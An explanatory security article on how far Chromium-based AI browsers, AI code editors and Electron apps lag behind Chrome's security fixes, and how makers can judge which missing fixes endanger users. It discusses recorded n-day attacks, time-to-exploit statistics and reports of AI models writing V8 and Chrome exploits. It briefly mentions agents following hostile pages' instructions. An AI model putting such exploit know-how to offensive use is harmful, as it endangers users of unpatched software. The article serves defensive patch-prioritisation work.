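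By the same measure, Dia was zero major versions behind Chrome in June after it moved to Chromium 149, because Chrome did not reach version 150 until June 30. But the version gap doesn't measure how long Dia's users had waited for the fixes in that update.

The website Chromium Drift automates this comparison for browsers. It gets some browsers' version numbers from public data feeds each time someone opens the page. For the others, an automated job downloads the browser once a day and extracts the version from its files. The site marks a browser blue if it has the same major version as Chrome, yellow if it is one behind, and red if it is two or more behind. Because updates roll out gradually, the site starts comparing other browsers against a new major version the day after Chrome's official release date.

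This is a sensible way to spot a browser that has stopped updating, but the colours depend only on major versions. A browser that is two weeks late with every fix can stay blue or yellow. Since Google shortened Chrome's release cycle, a browser turns red after about four weeks instead of eight.

The site's author also notes that some browsers have their own version numbers, which makes it hard to find out which Chromium version they contain. An AI browser might be labeled version 2.3 but contain Chromium 155. Its maker could make this easy to check by putting the full Chromium version in the About box and the release notes.

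### When an old version number is misleading

A product with an old major version may still have many of the newest security fixes, for example if it follows Extended Stable, a Chromium release line that Google maintains. Extended Stable gets a new major version every eight weeks and security fixes in between, which suits companies that want fewer large changes. Google offers its own Extended Stable builds of Chrome only for Windows and macOS.

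The full version number matters because two browsers with the same major version may not have the same security fixes. According to FORSMILE, on November 9 Google fixed the flaw that attackers were using that month, both in the regular release, 157.0.8103.50, and in Extended Stable, 156.0.8078.96. TrustList's *Chrome 157.0.8103.78 fixes 83 security bugs, five rated critical* records that Google moved Extended Stable to 156.0.8078.100 two days later. On November 12, one browser could have had 156.0.8078.100, with the fix, and another 156.0.8078.79, without it. Both would have reported "Chromium 156" and been yellow on Chromium Drift's scale.

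Developers can also *backport* a fix, copying it from a newer version into an older one without taking the rest of the newer version. Vivaldi does this for its browser, and Electron's maintainers do it for the release lines they support. The Chromium version number may stay the same after a backport, so counting every fix released since that version will overstate how many are missing. For an Electron app, the Electron version is the better guide, because Electron's release notes list the backported fixes.

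This uncertainty applies to part of the April list. Cursor's engine was five major versions behind Chrome, but its Electron line was still receiving fixes, so Cursor may have had some of the fixes from those five versions. The Chromium number alone is not enough to settle this, and Pedhapati's table does not include Electron versions.

A maker that relies on backports should publish the CVE numbers of the fixes it has copied. It already needs such a list for its own work, so publishing it would take little extra work. Without a published list, a buyer can reasonably treat the fixes as missing. The statement "we backport security fixes" isn't enough, because a maker could backport the ten most serious fixes and leave out the next hundred.

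Researchers can avoid the problem by testing whether known flaws are still present. Franken, Claeys and colleagues (2025) did this in *Shiny Shells, Rusty Cores* for the browsers built into televisions, e-readers, game consoles and cars. They couldn't inspect the closed software, so they asked volunteers to open a web page that ran the tests in the device's browser. The volunteers made 76 submissions, covering 53 products and 68 software versions. The researchers also reproduced publicly known vulnerabilities, which is stronger evidence that a fix is missing than a version number is.

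The results were much worse than anything in Pedhapati's list. In 24 of the 35 smart TVs and all five e-readers, the browser was at least three years behind current desktop versions, according to Briefly's *Your car's web browser may be on the road to cyber ruin*. Some devices already had an obsolete engine when they went on sale. The volunteers were self-selected and tested whatever they owned, so the proportions may not hold for all televisions, but this is unlikely to explain such long lags.

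The browser in a television, like the engine inside an AI code editor or chat app, is a minor feature of a product that people buy for other reasons. Franken and colleagues note in their slides that ordinary desktop browsers update automatically and make their versions easy to see. AI desktop apps generally update automatically too, but many don't show their engine version. Automatic updates let the makers of these apps close a version gap in days, while a television's owner may never receive a new engine.

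## Judging which missing fixes endanger users

Two products can lack the same 200 fixes and put their users in very different amounts of danger. A flaw in Chromium's image code matters a great deal in an app that displays strangers' pictures, and hardly at all in one that displays none. To decide which fixes deserve an emergency update, a maker can ask four questions about each flaw, in this order:

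1. Is the flaw in CISA's KEV catalogue of exploited flaws?
2. Can outside content reach the flawed code in this product?
3. Is the sandbox on in the part of the program that handles this content?
4. What could an attacker then read, change or run?

Anyone can search the catalogue in a minute. The other answers depend on how the product works, so customers will usually need the maker's help. The maker should not check every fix this way, because a single Chrome release can contain hundreds, and tracing each one through an application would probably take longer than merging the whole release.

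### Flaws that attackers already exploit

CISA (2025) describes the catalogue as a "living list" of flaws that carry significant risk to the US government. A binding directive requires civilian federal agencies to fix each one by a set date. For CVE-2026-2441, a flaw in how Chromium handles page styling, agencies had from February 17 to March 10, 2026, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026). Three weeks is a generous deadline for a browser engine. The directive does not bind private companies.

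The catalogue's entry for that flaw mentions web browsers that use Chromium, such as Chrome, Edge and Opera, but not code editors or chat apps, although many of those apps contain the same code. An administrator who searches for "Cursor" or "Slack" will miss the entry. It is safer to search for Chromium, find the version that fixed each flaw, and compare that version with the engine version in the product.

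A CISA listing means that someone has attacked the flaw, usually in Chrome itself. The attacker would still have to adapt the exploit to another product, but has already done much of the hard work of developing it. The absence of a listing is weaker evidence that a flaw hasn't been attacked, because CISA can list a flaw only after somebody notices an attack.

The catalogue also does not show how much an attacker gains from each flaw. *U.S. CISA adds Google Chromium V8 flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Paganini, 2026) describes CVE-2026-85046, which CISA added in September and which lets a hostile web page run code inside the sandbox. An earlier article, *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in Google Dawn to its Known Exploited* (Paganini, 2026), covers CVE-2026-5281, a flaw in Chromium's graphics code that helps only an attacker who has already taken over the process displaying the page. Both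 flaws score 8.8 out of 10 for severity. A maker that can ship only one of the two fixes today should normally choose the one for CVE-2026-85046, because that flaw gives an attacker a way in.

### Whether outside content can reach the flaw

*Reachability* means whether an attacker's content can get to flawed code in a given product. Electron's maintainers often address it in their security notices. In Electron's *10 posts tagged with "Security"*, the notices for two Chromium flaws that attackers were exploiting in 2019 apply to any application "that may run third-party or untrusted JavaScript". A flaw in the SQLite database affected only applications that used Web SQL, an old way for web pages to store data. The WebP image flaw of 2023 had a much wider reach because just displaying an image could trigger it, so the maintainers told developers to update any app that displayed content from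 its users.

Notices about flaws in Electron itself can describe even narrower conditions. The security tracker of NixOS, a Linux distribution, lists a flaw that affects only apps that serve sensitive data in a particular way and also load remote or untrusted content. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-34765* describes another that affects only apps that open several windows with different levels of trust. A developer can check conditions like these against the app's code fairly quickly. Chromium's release notes seldom include such conditions, so the developer of a desktop app has to work out whether the app uses the flawed component and who can send content to it.

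Whether a missing fix endangers users can change when the product gains a feature. In its second report on Cursor and Windsurf, OX Security listed six flaws as especially relevant to code editors, nearly all of them in DevTools, Chromium's tools for inspecting a web page. A chat app that never opens DevTools is probably safe from most of these. VS Code now has a DevTools button in the toolbar of its built-in browser, according to GitHub (2026), so its developers have more reason to care about such flaws.

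### The sandbox and what lies outside it

Electron's maintainers say a sandboxed process can use the processor and memory but cannot write to the disk or open its own windows. Electron has turned the sandbox on by default since version 20. But the maintainers know that many older apps still turn it off, often because their developers want the code that draws the window to use files directly. The maintainer who wrote the first draft of Electron's security guidelines left it off in one of his own apps until 2023. Turning it on took him about four days, including some unrelated tidying.

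Chromium's developers rate each flaw's severity for Chrome as Google builds it, with the sandbox on. In an app without a sandbox, a "high" flaw in the V8 JavaScript engine can be as dangerous as a "critical" one in Chrome, while a sandbox escape adds little danger.

In April 2026, Pedhapati of Hacktron had Claude Opus write a working exploit for the outdated engine in Discord's desktop app, according to Security Affairs' *AI Model Claude Opus turns bugs into exploits for just $2,283*. HEAL Security notes that Discord's main window ran without a sandbox, so an attacker would not have needed a separate flaw to escape one.

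The damage also depends on what the compromised window can make the program do. STAR Labs' *Breaking Out of Restricted Mode* (2025) describes how VS Code's main window can use a more privileged process to work with files and run terminal commands. A web page in a preview pane can't do this, but an attacker who got from the pane to the main window could.

These are typical answers for three kinds of product:

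| Question | Browser | Code editor with a preview pane | Chat app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue? | Yes or no, with browsers named in the entry | The same answer, but the entry won't name the editor | The same answer, but the entry won't name the app |
| Can outside content reach it? | Yes, for most flaws in the code that handles web pages | Yes, if the user or an agent opens web pages in the pane; otherwise mainly through project files | Yes for images and text; for scripts, only if the app opens web pages or mishandles a message |
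| Is the sandbox on? | Normally | It varies by window | It depends on the developer |
| What could an attacker touch? | Website data and logins; the whole computer after a sandbox escape | Source code, credentials and the terminal, if the attacker gets out of the pane | Conversations; also files, if the app can open them |

The V8 flaw from September 2026 would justify an emergency update to a browser, or to a code editor whose agent visits websites. It is less urgent in a chat app that opens every link in the user's ordinary browser, as long as the sandbox is on. An image flaw like the one from 2023 would be among the most urgent for the chat app, because anyone who can send its users a picture could try to exploit it.

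### The case against Cursor and Windsurf

In August 2025, OX Security published the first of that year's three reports on Cursor and Windsurf, covering the sandbox escape CVE-2025-4609. Google had fixed the flaw in Chromium 136, and OX Security reported that Microsoft had already shipped the fix in Edge and VS Code, but both AI editors still contained Chromium 132. An attacker could use the flaw only after taking over the process that displays a page, so the flaw alone was not enough to attack the editors' users.

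According to the second report, the fix had not arrived because both editors were forks of VS Code 1.99.3, while Microsoft was already on version 1.103.2. The gap was only four minor versions, but it left the editors' copies of Chromium six major versions behind.

OX Security looked up the editors' Chromium version in the US National Vulnerability Database and found at least 80 known flaws. Four were in the KEV catalogue: two in V8, one in the graphics code and one that allowed a sandbox escape on Windows. CISA had added one of the V8 flaws, CVE-2025-5419, on June 5. Google had also confirmed attacks that used a fifth flaw, CVE-2025-4664, which could leak data from one website to another and help an attacker take over accounts. OX Security conceded that a browser flaw "might not be directly applicable to a desktop application".

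By October the count had reached 94. In its third report, OX Security dated the editors' last Chromium update to March 21, 2025, when Cursor was at version 0.47.9. A customer's bug report shows that Cursor 1.7.53, built on October 20, still used the same Chromium version. Cursor's developers had therefore released new versions for seven months without updating Chromium.

The count of 94 may be too high because it doesn't account for backports. The bug report also shows that Cursor contained Electron 34.5.8, which may already have included some of the 94 fixes, perhaps even some for flaws in the KEV catalogue. OX Security called all 94 flaws "exploitable", which seems inconsistent with its earlier concession.

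The company's test is better evidence than its count. Its researchers tried to exploit one patched V8 flaw, CVE-2025-7656, in several editors. The exploit worked on old versions of VS Code and on the latest releases of Cursor and Windsurf, but failed on the current version of VS Code. The comparison with VS Code makes it very likely that the outdated engine was the cause. The test also showed that a web page could reach the flaw inside the editors.

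Backports would probably not have helped with this flaw. Google fixed it in Chrome 138 in July. Under Electron's release policy, the three supported lines would by then have contained Chromium 138, 136 and 134. The line Cursor used, with Chromium 132, would have just lost support.

The test made the editors crash. OX Security argued that an attacker could turn the same memory error into a way to run code, but did not demonstrate this in either editor. The argument is plausible because the flaw's public record, OSV's *CVE-2025-7656* (2025), warns that an attacker could "potentially exploit heap corruption" (damage to the program's working memory) and gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8. An official assessment from July 2025, reproduced in Arawa's *CVE-2025-7656* (2025), rates the possible technical impact as total but records no known exploitation.

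Under the KEV test, the four listed flaws should have taken priority over this one, unless Electron's maintainers had already backported the fixes for them. OX Security did not report testing those four.

### The replies from the two companies

OX Security contacted both companies on October 12, 2025. Windsurf had not responded when the third report came out. Cursor replied, "We consider self-DOS to be out of scope." A denial of service (DoS) attack stops a program from working, so Cursor was treating the problem as a crash that users could only inflict on themselves.

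Companies that reward people for reporting flaws often exclude simple crashes, because the user can restart the program. Cursor's reply was therefore defensible as a decision about a reward, but it was a poor response to the security problem, because the crash was evidence that the latest Cursor lacked a fix that had been public for three months, and a user who opens someone else's hostile page has not really attacked himself.

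Cursor's security team gave a fuller answer later that month in a thread on its forum, *Fix your know 94 vulnerabilities you selfish devs*. It acknowledged that Cursor's engine lagged behind upstream and that the editor had inherited known flaws. The team reviewed them and found no way to attack a user who did nothing, and pointed out that nobody had demonstrated more than a crash. In OX Security's test, the user had to follow a link to the attacker's page. Cursor also asks for approval before its agent uses the browser, unless the user has changed the settings. The team expected to ship fixes for the known flaws by the end of October.

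The team was right that OX Security had not shown an attacker taking over a developer's computer. But requiring a click protects users only modestly, and the severity score of 8.8 already accounts for the need for user action. An approval prompt helps if the user recognises a suspicious address, but a hostile page can have an ordinary-looking one, and the prompt cannot show whether the page will attack the engine.

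OX Security made the stronger case about what Cursor should do, and Cursor in effect agreed by promising the fixes. Cursor may also have lost customers over its first reply. One person in the thread wrote that their employer had banned Cursor because of how it responded. Someone later found that Cursor contained Chromium 138.0.7204.251, a version new enough to include the fix for the tested flaw. Komodo Research's *Patch the Browser you Code in* (2025) noted that Windsurf's October release notes listed a newer engine.

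### The defence that desktop apps don't run untrusted code

Developers of desktop apps can argue that most engine flaws don't matter to them because their apps never load hostile pages. Electron's security guide partly supports this. It warns that showing arbitrary content from untrusted sources is "a severe security risk that Electron is not intended to handle", but adds that the most popular Electron apps, such as Slack, VS Code and Atom (retired in 2022), display mainly local or trusted content.

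That description is out of date for VS Code. Since July 2026, its agents have been able to open web pages, follow links, click buttons and read what they find, and the feature is on by default. Much of this activity is harmless because developers mostly use the feature to test websites they are building on their own computers. But the VS Code documentation page *Use browser tools with agents* also recommends it for public pages, which may contain code from anyone.

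Each page that a VS Code agent opens by itself gets a temporary session without access to the cookies or stored data of the user's other tabs. The agent cannot see a tab the user opened unless the user shares it. These measures protect the user's logins if an agent follows a hostile page's instructions, but an attacker who exploits an unpatched flaw in the browser engine may be able to get around them.

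Cursor's agent can "navigate anywhere on the web", according to Cursor's *Browser*. Its browser keeps cookies and logins between sessions in the same project, whereas VS Code's sessions are temporary. By default, the agent needs the user's approval for each action. Users can turn this off, but Cursor warns them never to do so with unfamiliar websites. Employers can limit the agent to a list of approved sites, though a link or redirect on one of those sites can still take it to a site that isn't on the list.

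Project files are outside content too. VS Code and its forks have a restricted mode for folders the user doesn't trust, but Cursor leaves the prompt for it off by default because the mode disables AI features. Cursor's *Agent Security* suggests opening untrusted projects in a basic text editor instead. The advice is sensible, but people often use an AI editor to understand someone else's code.

OX Security listed hostile extensions, tutorials and project README files among the ways to deliver an attack. Extensions are the least convincing example, because an editor extension can normally read files and run programs without exploiting a browser flaw. Tutorials and README files pose a more serious risk, since an agent may open them while looking for help with a task.

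Other AI desktop apps have also added browsers. Snowflake's *Agentic Browser* suggests asking the agent to look things up in online documentation. MiniMax lets users of its app choose whether ordinary web pages open in the built-in browser or the system's default one. Opening them in an up-to-date default browser has a security benefit that MiniMax does not advertise, because it keeps those pages away from whatever engine the app contains.

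The defence still works for an app that displays only its own files and opens every link in the user's browser. A maker who relies on it should be able to explain how the app prevents other pages from loading, and should reconsider the defence whenever the app gains a feature that opens web content.

### How outside content crosses into privileged code

Even an app that opens no web pages may accept content from outside. *Buzz to Boom* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies apps that register their own type of link with the operating system. When someone clicks such a link in an ordinary browser and confirms, the operating system starts the app and passes it the link's contents, which an attacker may have written.

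An Electron app runs as several processes that send messages to one another. The processes that draw its windows normally have few powers, while a main process can use files and run commands. If the main process trusts a message that contains an attacker's text, it may carry out the attacker's instructions, even though the window that sent the message was sandboxed.

The researchers collected 589 open-source Electron apps that handled such links and had more than 100 stars on GitHub. They had Claude Opus 4.7 read each app's code and look for routes from outside content to dangerous functions. It flagged 116 apps. The researchers then tested each stage of a suspected route separately with large numbers of automatically generated inputs, and checked whether the complete route worked in the real app. This produced 26 candidates, and human experts rejected three.

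That left 23 previously unknown flaws. An attacker could use 22 of them to run commands on the user's computer and the other to write files anywhere. The affected apps included the AI chat clients Cherry Studio and DeepChat, whose developers have since fixed the flaws. The paper describes 18 of the flaws in detail, and an attacker could exploit at least 13 of those even with Electron's recommended default settings, including the sandbox.

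These are flaws in the apps' own code, so a newer version of Chromium would not remove them, but they can make a missing engine fix more dangerous. An attacker who uses an old V8 flaw to take over a window can usually send the same messages as the window. If the main process does not check those messages carefully enough, the attacker can get past the sandbox without a second engine flaw. Yu and colleagues also warn that in an app with an old Electron version and no sandbox, a known V8 flaw may be enough to let an attacker run any code.

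The 23 flaws amount to about 4% of the apps, but this is not an estimate for all Electron software, because the researchers deliberately chose apps that accept links from outside, and closed products such as Claude and ChatGPT were not eligible. The researchers may also have missed some flaws. Claude had flagged 90 apps that testing did not confirm. Two experts examined 30 of them and found nothing exploitable, though a sample of that size could easily miss a few.

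A maker's usual tests may also miss flaws of this kind. When the researchers tested each app as a whole, they found only six of the 23 within a four-hour limit. Their own method, which tests each app stage by stage, took about half an hour per app on average. They have published the tool, so the maker of an Electron app could run a similar check before each release.

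## Estimating how soon a published fix will be attacked

A maker that knows which fixes matter still has to decide how quickly to ship them. Merging once a month would be safe enough if attackers needed a year to exploit a published fix, but hardly any maker could keep up if they needed two days. The most direct evidence of how long they take comes from the few attacks on Chromium products that researchers have caught and dated.

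### Recorded attacks on Chromium and its forks

In December 2022, Google's Threat Analysis Group discovered an attack that sent people in the United Arab Emirates text messages with malicious links. The links targeted the newest version of Samsung Internet, Samsung's Chromium-based browser. *Spyware vendors use 0-days and n-days against popular platforms* (Lecigne, 2023) connects the attack to the commercial spyware trade, in which the group tracks more than 30 companies.

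Updating would not have protected the targets, because Samsung's latest browser version still contained Chromium 102, which was seven months old according to Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023). The attackers combined zero-days with older flaws, including a sandbox escape that Google had fixed in Chrome in August, about four months earlier. Samsung shipped the fix at the end of December.

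Chromium 102 also lacked some newer defences, and Lecigne writes that the attackers would have needed additional flaws to bypass them. A maker that backports only individual fixes to an old engine may leave its users without such defences.

Attackers may prefer a fork because it is behind on patches. Vumetric's *Predator spyware sold with Chrome, Android zero-day exploits to monitor targets* (2022) describes an earlier case in which attackers used n-days against Samsung's browser. Google's researchers guessed that the attackers had no exploit for the current version of Chrome. Lecigne adds that attackers have sometimes redirected people from Chrome to Samsung's browser, so keeping Chrome up to date doesn't fully protect someone with an outdated browser on the same phone.

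In July 2024, attackers used the website of Mongolia's foreign ministry to target visitors running Chrome on Android. Lecigne (2024), in *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits*, links the attack with moderate confidence to APT29, a group backed by the Russian government. The attack relied on two Chrome flaws that other attackers had used as zero-days in May. Google had since fixed both, but the exploit still worked on phones running Chrome 121, 122 or 123, where it stole cookies, saved passwords and browsing history.

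One of the two exploits was adapted from one that NSO Group, a spyware company, had used in May. A fork is still at risk from a zero-day after Google fixes it, because other attackers can copy an exploit that already works. NSO's version covered Chrome 107 to 124, while the adapted one covered only three versions. A fork might be lucky enough to use an engine version that a particular exploit doesn't cover.

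Tencent's messaging app WeChat is closer to an AI desktop app because it opens links in its own copy of Chromium. *Recent Chromium bug used to attack Chinese WeChat users* (Cimpanu, 2021) reports that in April 2021, attackers sent malicious links to people using WeChat on Windows. They had adapted exploit code that researchers published about a week earlier. That code could not escape Chromium's sandbox, so the attack apparently worked because WeChat had left the sandbox off. Tencent shipped the fixes quickly. When Cimpanu wrote, researchers had published exploits for two flaws, and Chrome itself had a fix for only one of them.

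Tencent was much slower on Android. Cisco Talos' *Vulnerability in Tencent WeChat custom browser could lead to remote code execution* found that WeChat's embedded browser used a version of V8 from October 2020. A V8 flaw that Chromium's developers had fixed in June 2023 was still unpatched in the app in April 2024, and Cisco Talos had seen attackers exploiting it. Tencent released a new version of the app in June 2024, but the researchers' test phone did not install it automatically.

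Trend Micro's *MOONSHINE Exploit Kit and DarkNimbus Backdoor Enabling Earth Minotaur’s Multi-Platform Attacks* describes ready-made attack software that exploits old browser engines in Android messaging apps. Its users mainly targeted Tibetans and Uyghurs. By 2024, Trend Micro had identified at least 55 servers running the kit. The Chromium flaws it used had CVE numbers from 2016 to 2020. The kit contained code for attacking several apps, including Line and Messenger, but Trend Micro saw it succeed only against WeChat. Trend Micro believes that the exploit Cisco Talos found belongs to the same kit.

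| Target | Attack | Flaw or exploit public since | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeChat for Windows | April 2021 | April 2021 | About a week |
| Chrome on Android, in Italy, Malaysia and Kazakhstan | November 2022 | October 2022 | About a month |
| Samsung Internet, in the United Arab Emirates | December 2022 | August 2022 | About four months |
| Chrome on Android, visitors to a Mongolian government site | July 2024 | May 2024 | About two months |
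| WeChat for Android | Reported in 2024 | June 2023 | Still open after ten months |
| Android messaging apps (MOONSHINE) | Still active in 2024 | 2016 to 2020 | Four to eight years |

Most of these intervals end when researchers discovered the attack, which may have started earlier, so they can't establish how much time a maker has to patch. The first row shows that a week can be too long once exploit code is public, and the last row shows that attackers keep using a flaw for as long as some product still contains it.

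### No recorded attack on an AI browser or editor

There appears to be no public report of a real attack on an AI browser or AI code editor through an outdated engine, though researchers have found serious flaws in such products. Hacktron's *Security research & insights* includes findings from its own research on Atlas, Comet and Google's AI editor Antigravity, and OX Security crashed Cursor and Windsurf in tests.

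The lack of reported attacks is only mildly reassuring. Most AI browsers are new, and their makers have had little time to fall years behind. An attack also goes unreported unless someone notices it and traces it to the engine. Trend Micro learned much of what it knows about MOONSHINE because the attackers had left a server containing their tools and logs exposed. If someone stole a developer's access token through an old engine, the victim might see only a suspicious login and never suspect the editor.

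Attackers may also have had little need for engine flaws, because prompt injection, hostile extensions and ordinary phishing can reach some of the same data with less work. This could change if those methods become harder to use or engine exploits become easier to develop.

### How long attackers take

Security companies publish many figures for "time to exploit", the interval between a flaw's disclosure or patch and the first known attack. The latest figures disagree so widely that a maker could use them to justify almost any schedule:

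| Source of the figure | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Mandiant | Mean time from patch to exploitation, 2025 | −7 days |
| Zero Day Clock | Median time from disclosure to exploitation, 2025 | 0 days |
| Rapid7 | Median time from publication to listing in the KEV catalogue, 2025 | 5 days |
| Flashpoint | Average time to exploit, 2025 | 44 days |
| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | Median time from disclosure to the first evidence of exploitation, leaving out zero-days | 298 days |

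The first figure comes from Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the earlier values of 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024. A negative value means that attacks began, on average, before a patch was available, which is possible only if the average includes zero-days.

The average time between a patch and an attack doesn't show how many flaws a maker could fix in time. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws in a year, five of them 40 days before the patch and five 26 days after it. The mean is −7 days, but a maker that shipped every fix within two weeks of the patch would be in time for five of the ten.

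A median time to exploitation has the same weakness. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, uses data from the Zero Day Clock, a project that tracks exploitation times. In such data, a median of zero means that attackers were using at least half of the exploited flaws by the day of disclosure. It doesn't show how quickly they exploited the rest, which are the flaws a fork's maker can still protect its users from.

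The proportion of zero-days depends on which flaws a company counts. Mandiant found that attackers had used 70% of the exploited flaws from 2023 as zero-days, and that the average time to exploit had fallen from 32 days to five, according to Breaker Rolfe (2024), in *Google Mandiant*. TechRadar's *Forget zero-days* reports that Flashpoint, which also sells security services, found that over 80% of the exploited flaws in its sample were n-days. Mandiant's sample contained only flaws disclosed in 2023, while Flashpoint's covered four years of exploited flaws. A flaw that attackers first use three years after disclosure is unlikely to appear in a sample like Mandiant's, which may explain part of the difference.

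Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) measures the time until CISA lists a flaw, which is not the same as the time until someone attacks it. The median was five days in 2025, down from 8.5 the year before, but the mean was 28.5 days because a minority of flaws were listed much later.

In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, examine where recorded dates of first exploitation come from. They collected public records on 3,758 exploited flaws. For 2,401 of them, the earliest evidence was the date on which a catalogue listed the flaw. The earliest evidence was a first-hand observation for only 875, nearly always by a honeypot, a decoy computer that records attacks.

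Catalogues often add many old flaws at once. CISA listed 287 on the day it launched the KEV catalogue in 2021, although attacks on them had begun earlier, in some cases by years. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy excluded such batches from their intervals. They also found that 40% of the exploitation dates in their first attempt were dates on which someone had published exploit code. Correcting this reduced the number of flaws "exploited before disclosure" from 458 to 86.

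In their final data, 2,389 flaws had evidence of exploitation dated after disclosure. The median time from disclosure to that evidence was 298 days, but for a quarter it was less than 28 days. Many of the evidence dates are late because they come from catalogues, so the real times were probably shorter. A maker with a 30-day patch lag would have been too late for at least a quarter of these flaws.

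None of these figures is specific to browsers, and according to Flashpoint, attackers concentrate on firewalls and other equipment at the edge of company networks. The figures are also measured from disclosure or the patch's release, but a Chromium fix can appear in public source code days before either.

### Most flaws are never exploited

The averages above cover only flaws that attackers exploited. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, also counted flaws with no evidence of exploitation. He followed 9,246 flaws that 13 large US organisations, including Google, Apple and Microsoft, published between January 2024 and March 2026. By late October 2026, there was evidence that attackers had exploited 2.4% of them. For other groups of companies, the share was between 1.4% and 1.6%.

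Attackers were already using 57% of the exploited flaws when the organisations published them. They began using the other 95 or so afterwards, which is roughly 1% of the flaws that were not already under attack. The first evidence of an attack appeared within 90 days for only about 40 of those 95. By this count, a newly published flaw that nobody is exploiting yet has about a one in 200 chance of a known attack in the next three months.

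These odds may be too low for Chromium, because browsers are attractive targets and the odds exclude undetected attacks. But they roughly match Chrome's record in 2026. In *Browser Security in the Age of Mythos*, Litty (2026), who works for the browser security vendor Menlo Security, counted more than 800 Chrome security fixes between May 12 and June 16. The year's eighth exploited Chrome zero-day did not come until November.

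More fixes don't necessarily mean more attacks, either. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the organisations in Mosk's study early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding flaws. Their disclosures more than doubled relative to those of Chinese and Russian technology companies, which had no access. The number of their flaws that were exploited did not change significantly relative to other large companies outside China. Mosk calls the resulting fall in the share of exploited flaws suggestive rather than established, partly because so few organisations had access.

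The size of an update is a poor guide to its urgency. In September 2026, Google fixed a dozen Chrome flaws in one update, and attackers were already using one of them (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Google patches multiple browser bugs including one that was under active exploitation*). A maker that postponed that update because it was small would have left its users open to a known attack.

### How AI models change the timing

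Historical figures may overstate how long makers have to ship a fix before it is attacked, because AI models now do part of the work of turning a fix into an exploit. In the best-known example, an April 2026 experiment, Pedhapati had Claude Opus 4.6 exploit a known V8 flaw in Discord's outdated engine. After a week, the exploit opened the computer's calculator, a standard, harmless way to show that an attacker could run other programs too.

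The AI models cost $2,283, nearly all of it for Opus, and Pedhapati spent about 20 hours helping when the model got stuck. Security Affairs puts the total cost at about $6,283, which presumably includes his time. Google pays $10,000 for a valid V8 exploit through one of its reward programmes, so a legal reward could have covered the cost. The result suggests that a small team without a large budget could attack an engine that is a month behind.

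Pedhapati's exploit doesn't show that Opus 4.6 could have built it alone, or that an amateur could have built it with the model's help. Pedhapati is an expert, and he reports that the model guessed instead of checking, lost track of its work and did not recover from dead ends by itself. He also had no sandbox to escape, so his target was easier than a browser. He would have needed another flaw in Discord's website to deliver the exploit to real users. One success against one app is not enough to estimate how long the next exploit would take.

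Later results suggest that models need less help. Hacktron tested GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, GPT-5.6 Sol Medium and Grok 4.5 on writing a Chrome exploit. It reports that Sol Ultra produced a complete chain (the series of exploits needed for a full attack), but the other two models failed. The test used about 2.1 billion tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), slightly fewer than the April experiment.

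*ExploitBench* (2026) is a broader test that uses 41 V8 flaws Chromium's developers had already fixed. When the benchmark appeared in May, publicly available models could reach the flawed code in nearly every case. They could usually crash the engine with some kinds of flaw but rarely with others.

Mosk reports ExploitBench scores that reflect the share of attack goals each model achieved. Mythos Preview scored 57.2, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview, and the public versions of the other two models limit dangerous hacking requests. Newer models have come out since, so these scores are better read as a minimum for what AI can now do.

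Attackers who rely on freely downloadable models may be some way behind those who use leading models. In another Hacktron test, two leading models successfully used a working exploit for the programming language PHP against a new target, while three open models failed. Using a Chrome exploit against an AI editor is a similar task, though the difficulties may differ because PHP runs on web servers.

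Attacking an up-to-date browser is still slower. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes how researchers used AI tools to find new flaws in Chrome and combine five of them into one attack, which took three months of part-time work in spring 2026. Pedhapati needed only a week against an old engine without a sandbox, though the two projects had different goals and methods. A product that keeps its engine current and its sandbox on forces attackers to do the slower work.

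Criminals have also begun to use these abilities. For the first time, Google has found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the exploit first.

Pedhapati suggests that Chromium's developers should not publish V8 fixes until Chrome's stable release is ready. This would reduce the risk for Chrome's users but do little for a fork, whose patch lag starts with that release. It might even lengthen the lag, because the fork's developers would see the new code later and have less time to prepare the merge.

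### A simple model of the risk

A short formula can show how much a patch lag matters under different assumptions. Suppose that attackers will eventually exploit a certain flaw, that they take *m* days on average, and that the chance of a first attack is the same every day until it happens. The probability that they attack within a lag of *L* days is then

P = 1 − exp(−*L*/*m*)

With a lag of 30 days, the probability is 39% if attackers take 60 days on average to produce an exploit, and 95% if they take ten. So a tolerable schedule can become very risky when attackers speed up, even if the maker works as fast as before. To keep the probability at 10%, the maker would have to ship within about six days in the first case and about one day in the second.

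These percentages are far too high for an ordinary flaw, because most flaws are never exploited. If *q* is the probability that attackers will ever exploit the flaw, the result becomes

P = *q* × (1 − exp(−*L*/*m*))

Mosk's data suggest a *q* of about 1% for flaws that attackers are not already exploiting at publication. With that *q*, even a 30-day lag carries a risk below 1% for a single flaw. But a fork that skips one Chromium release may lack 200 fixes. The chance that attackers exploit at least one of *n* unpatched flaws is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. The last column below uses *n* = 200.

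| Patch lag | Average time to exploit | A flaw that attackers will certainly exploit | A flaw with a 1% chance of ever being exploited | At least one of 200 such flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 60 days | 3% | 0.03% | 6% |
| 2 days | 10 days | 18% | 0.18% | 30% |
| 7 days | 60 days | 11% | 0.11% | 20% |
| 7 days | 10 days | 50% | 0.50% | 64% |
| 30 days | 60 days | 39% | 0.39% | 55% |
| 30 days | 10 days | 95% | 0.95% | 85% |

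A developer who predicts that attackers won't use a particular missing fix in the next month will nearly always be right, but attackers may well use at least one fix from the whole batch in that time. This is another reason to merge complete releases promptly.

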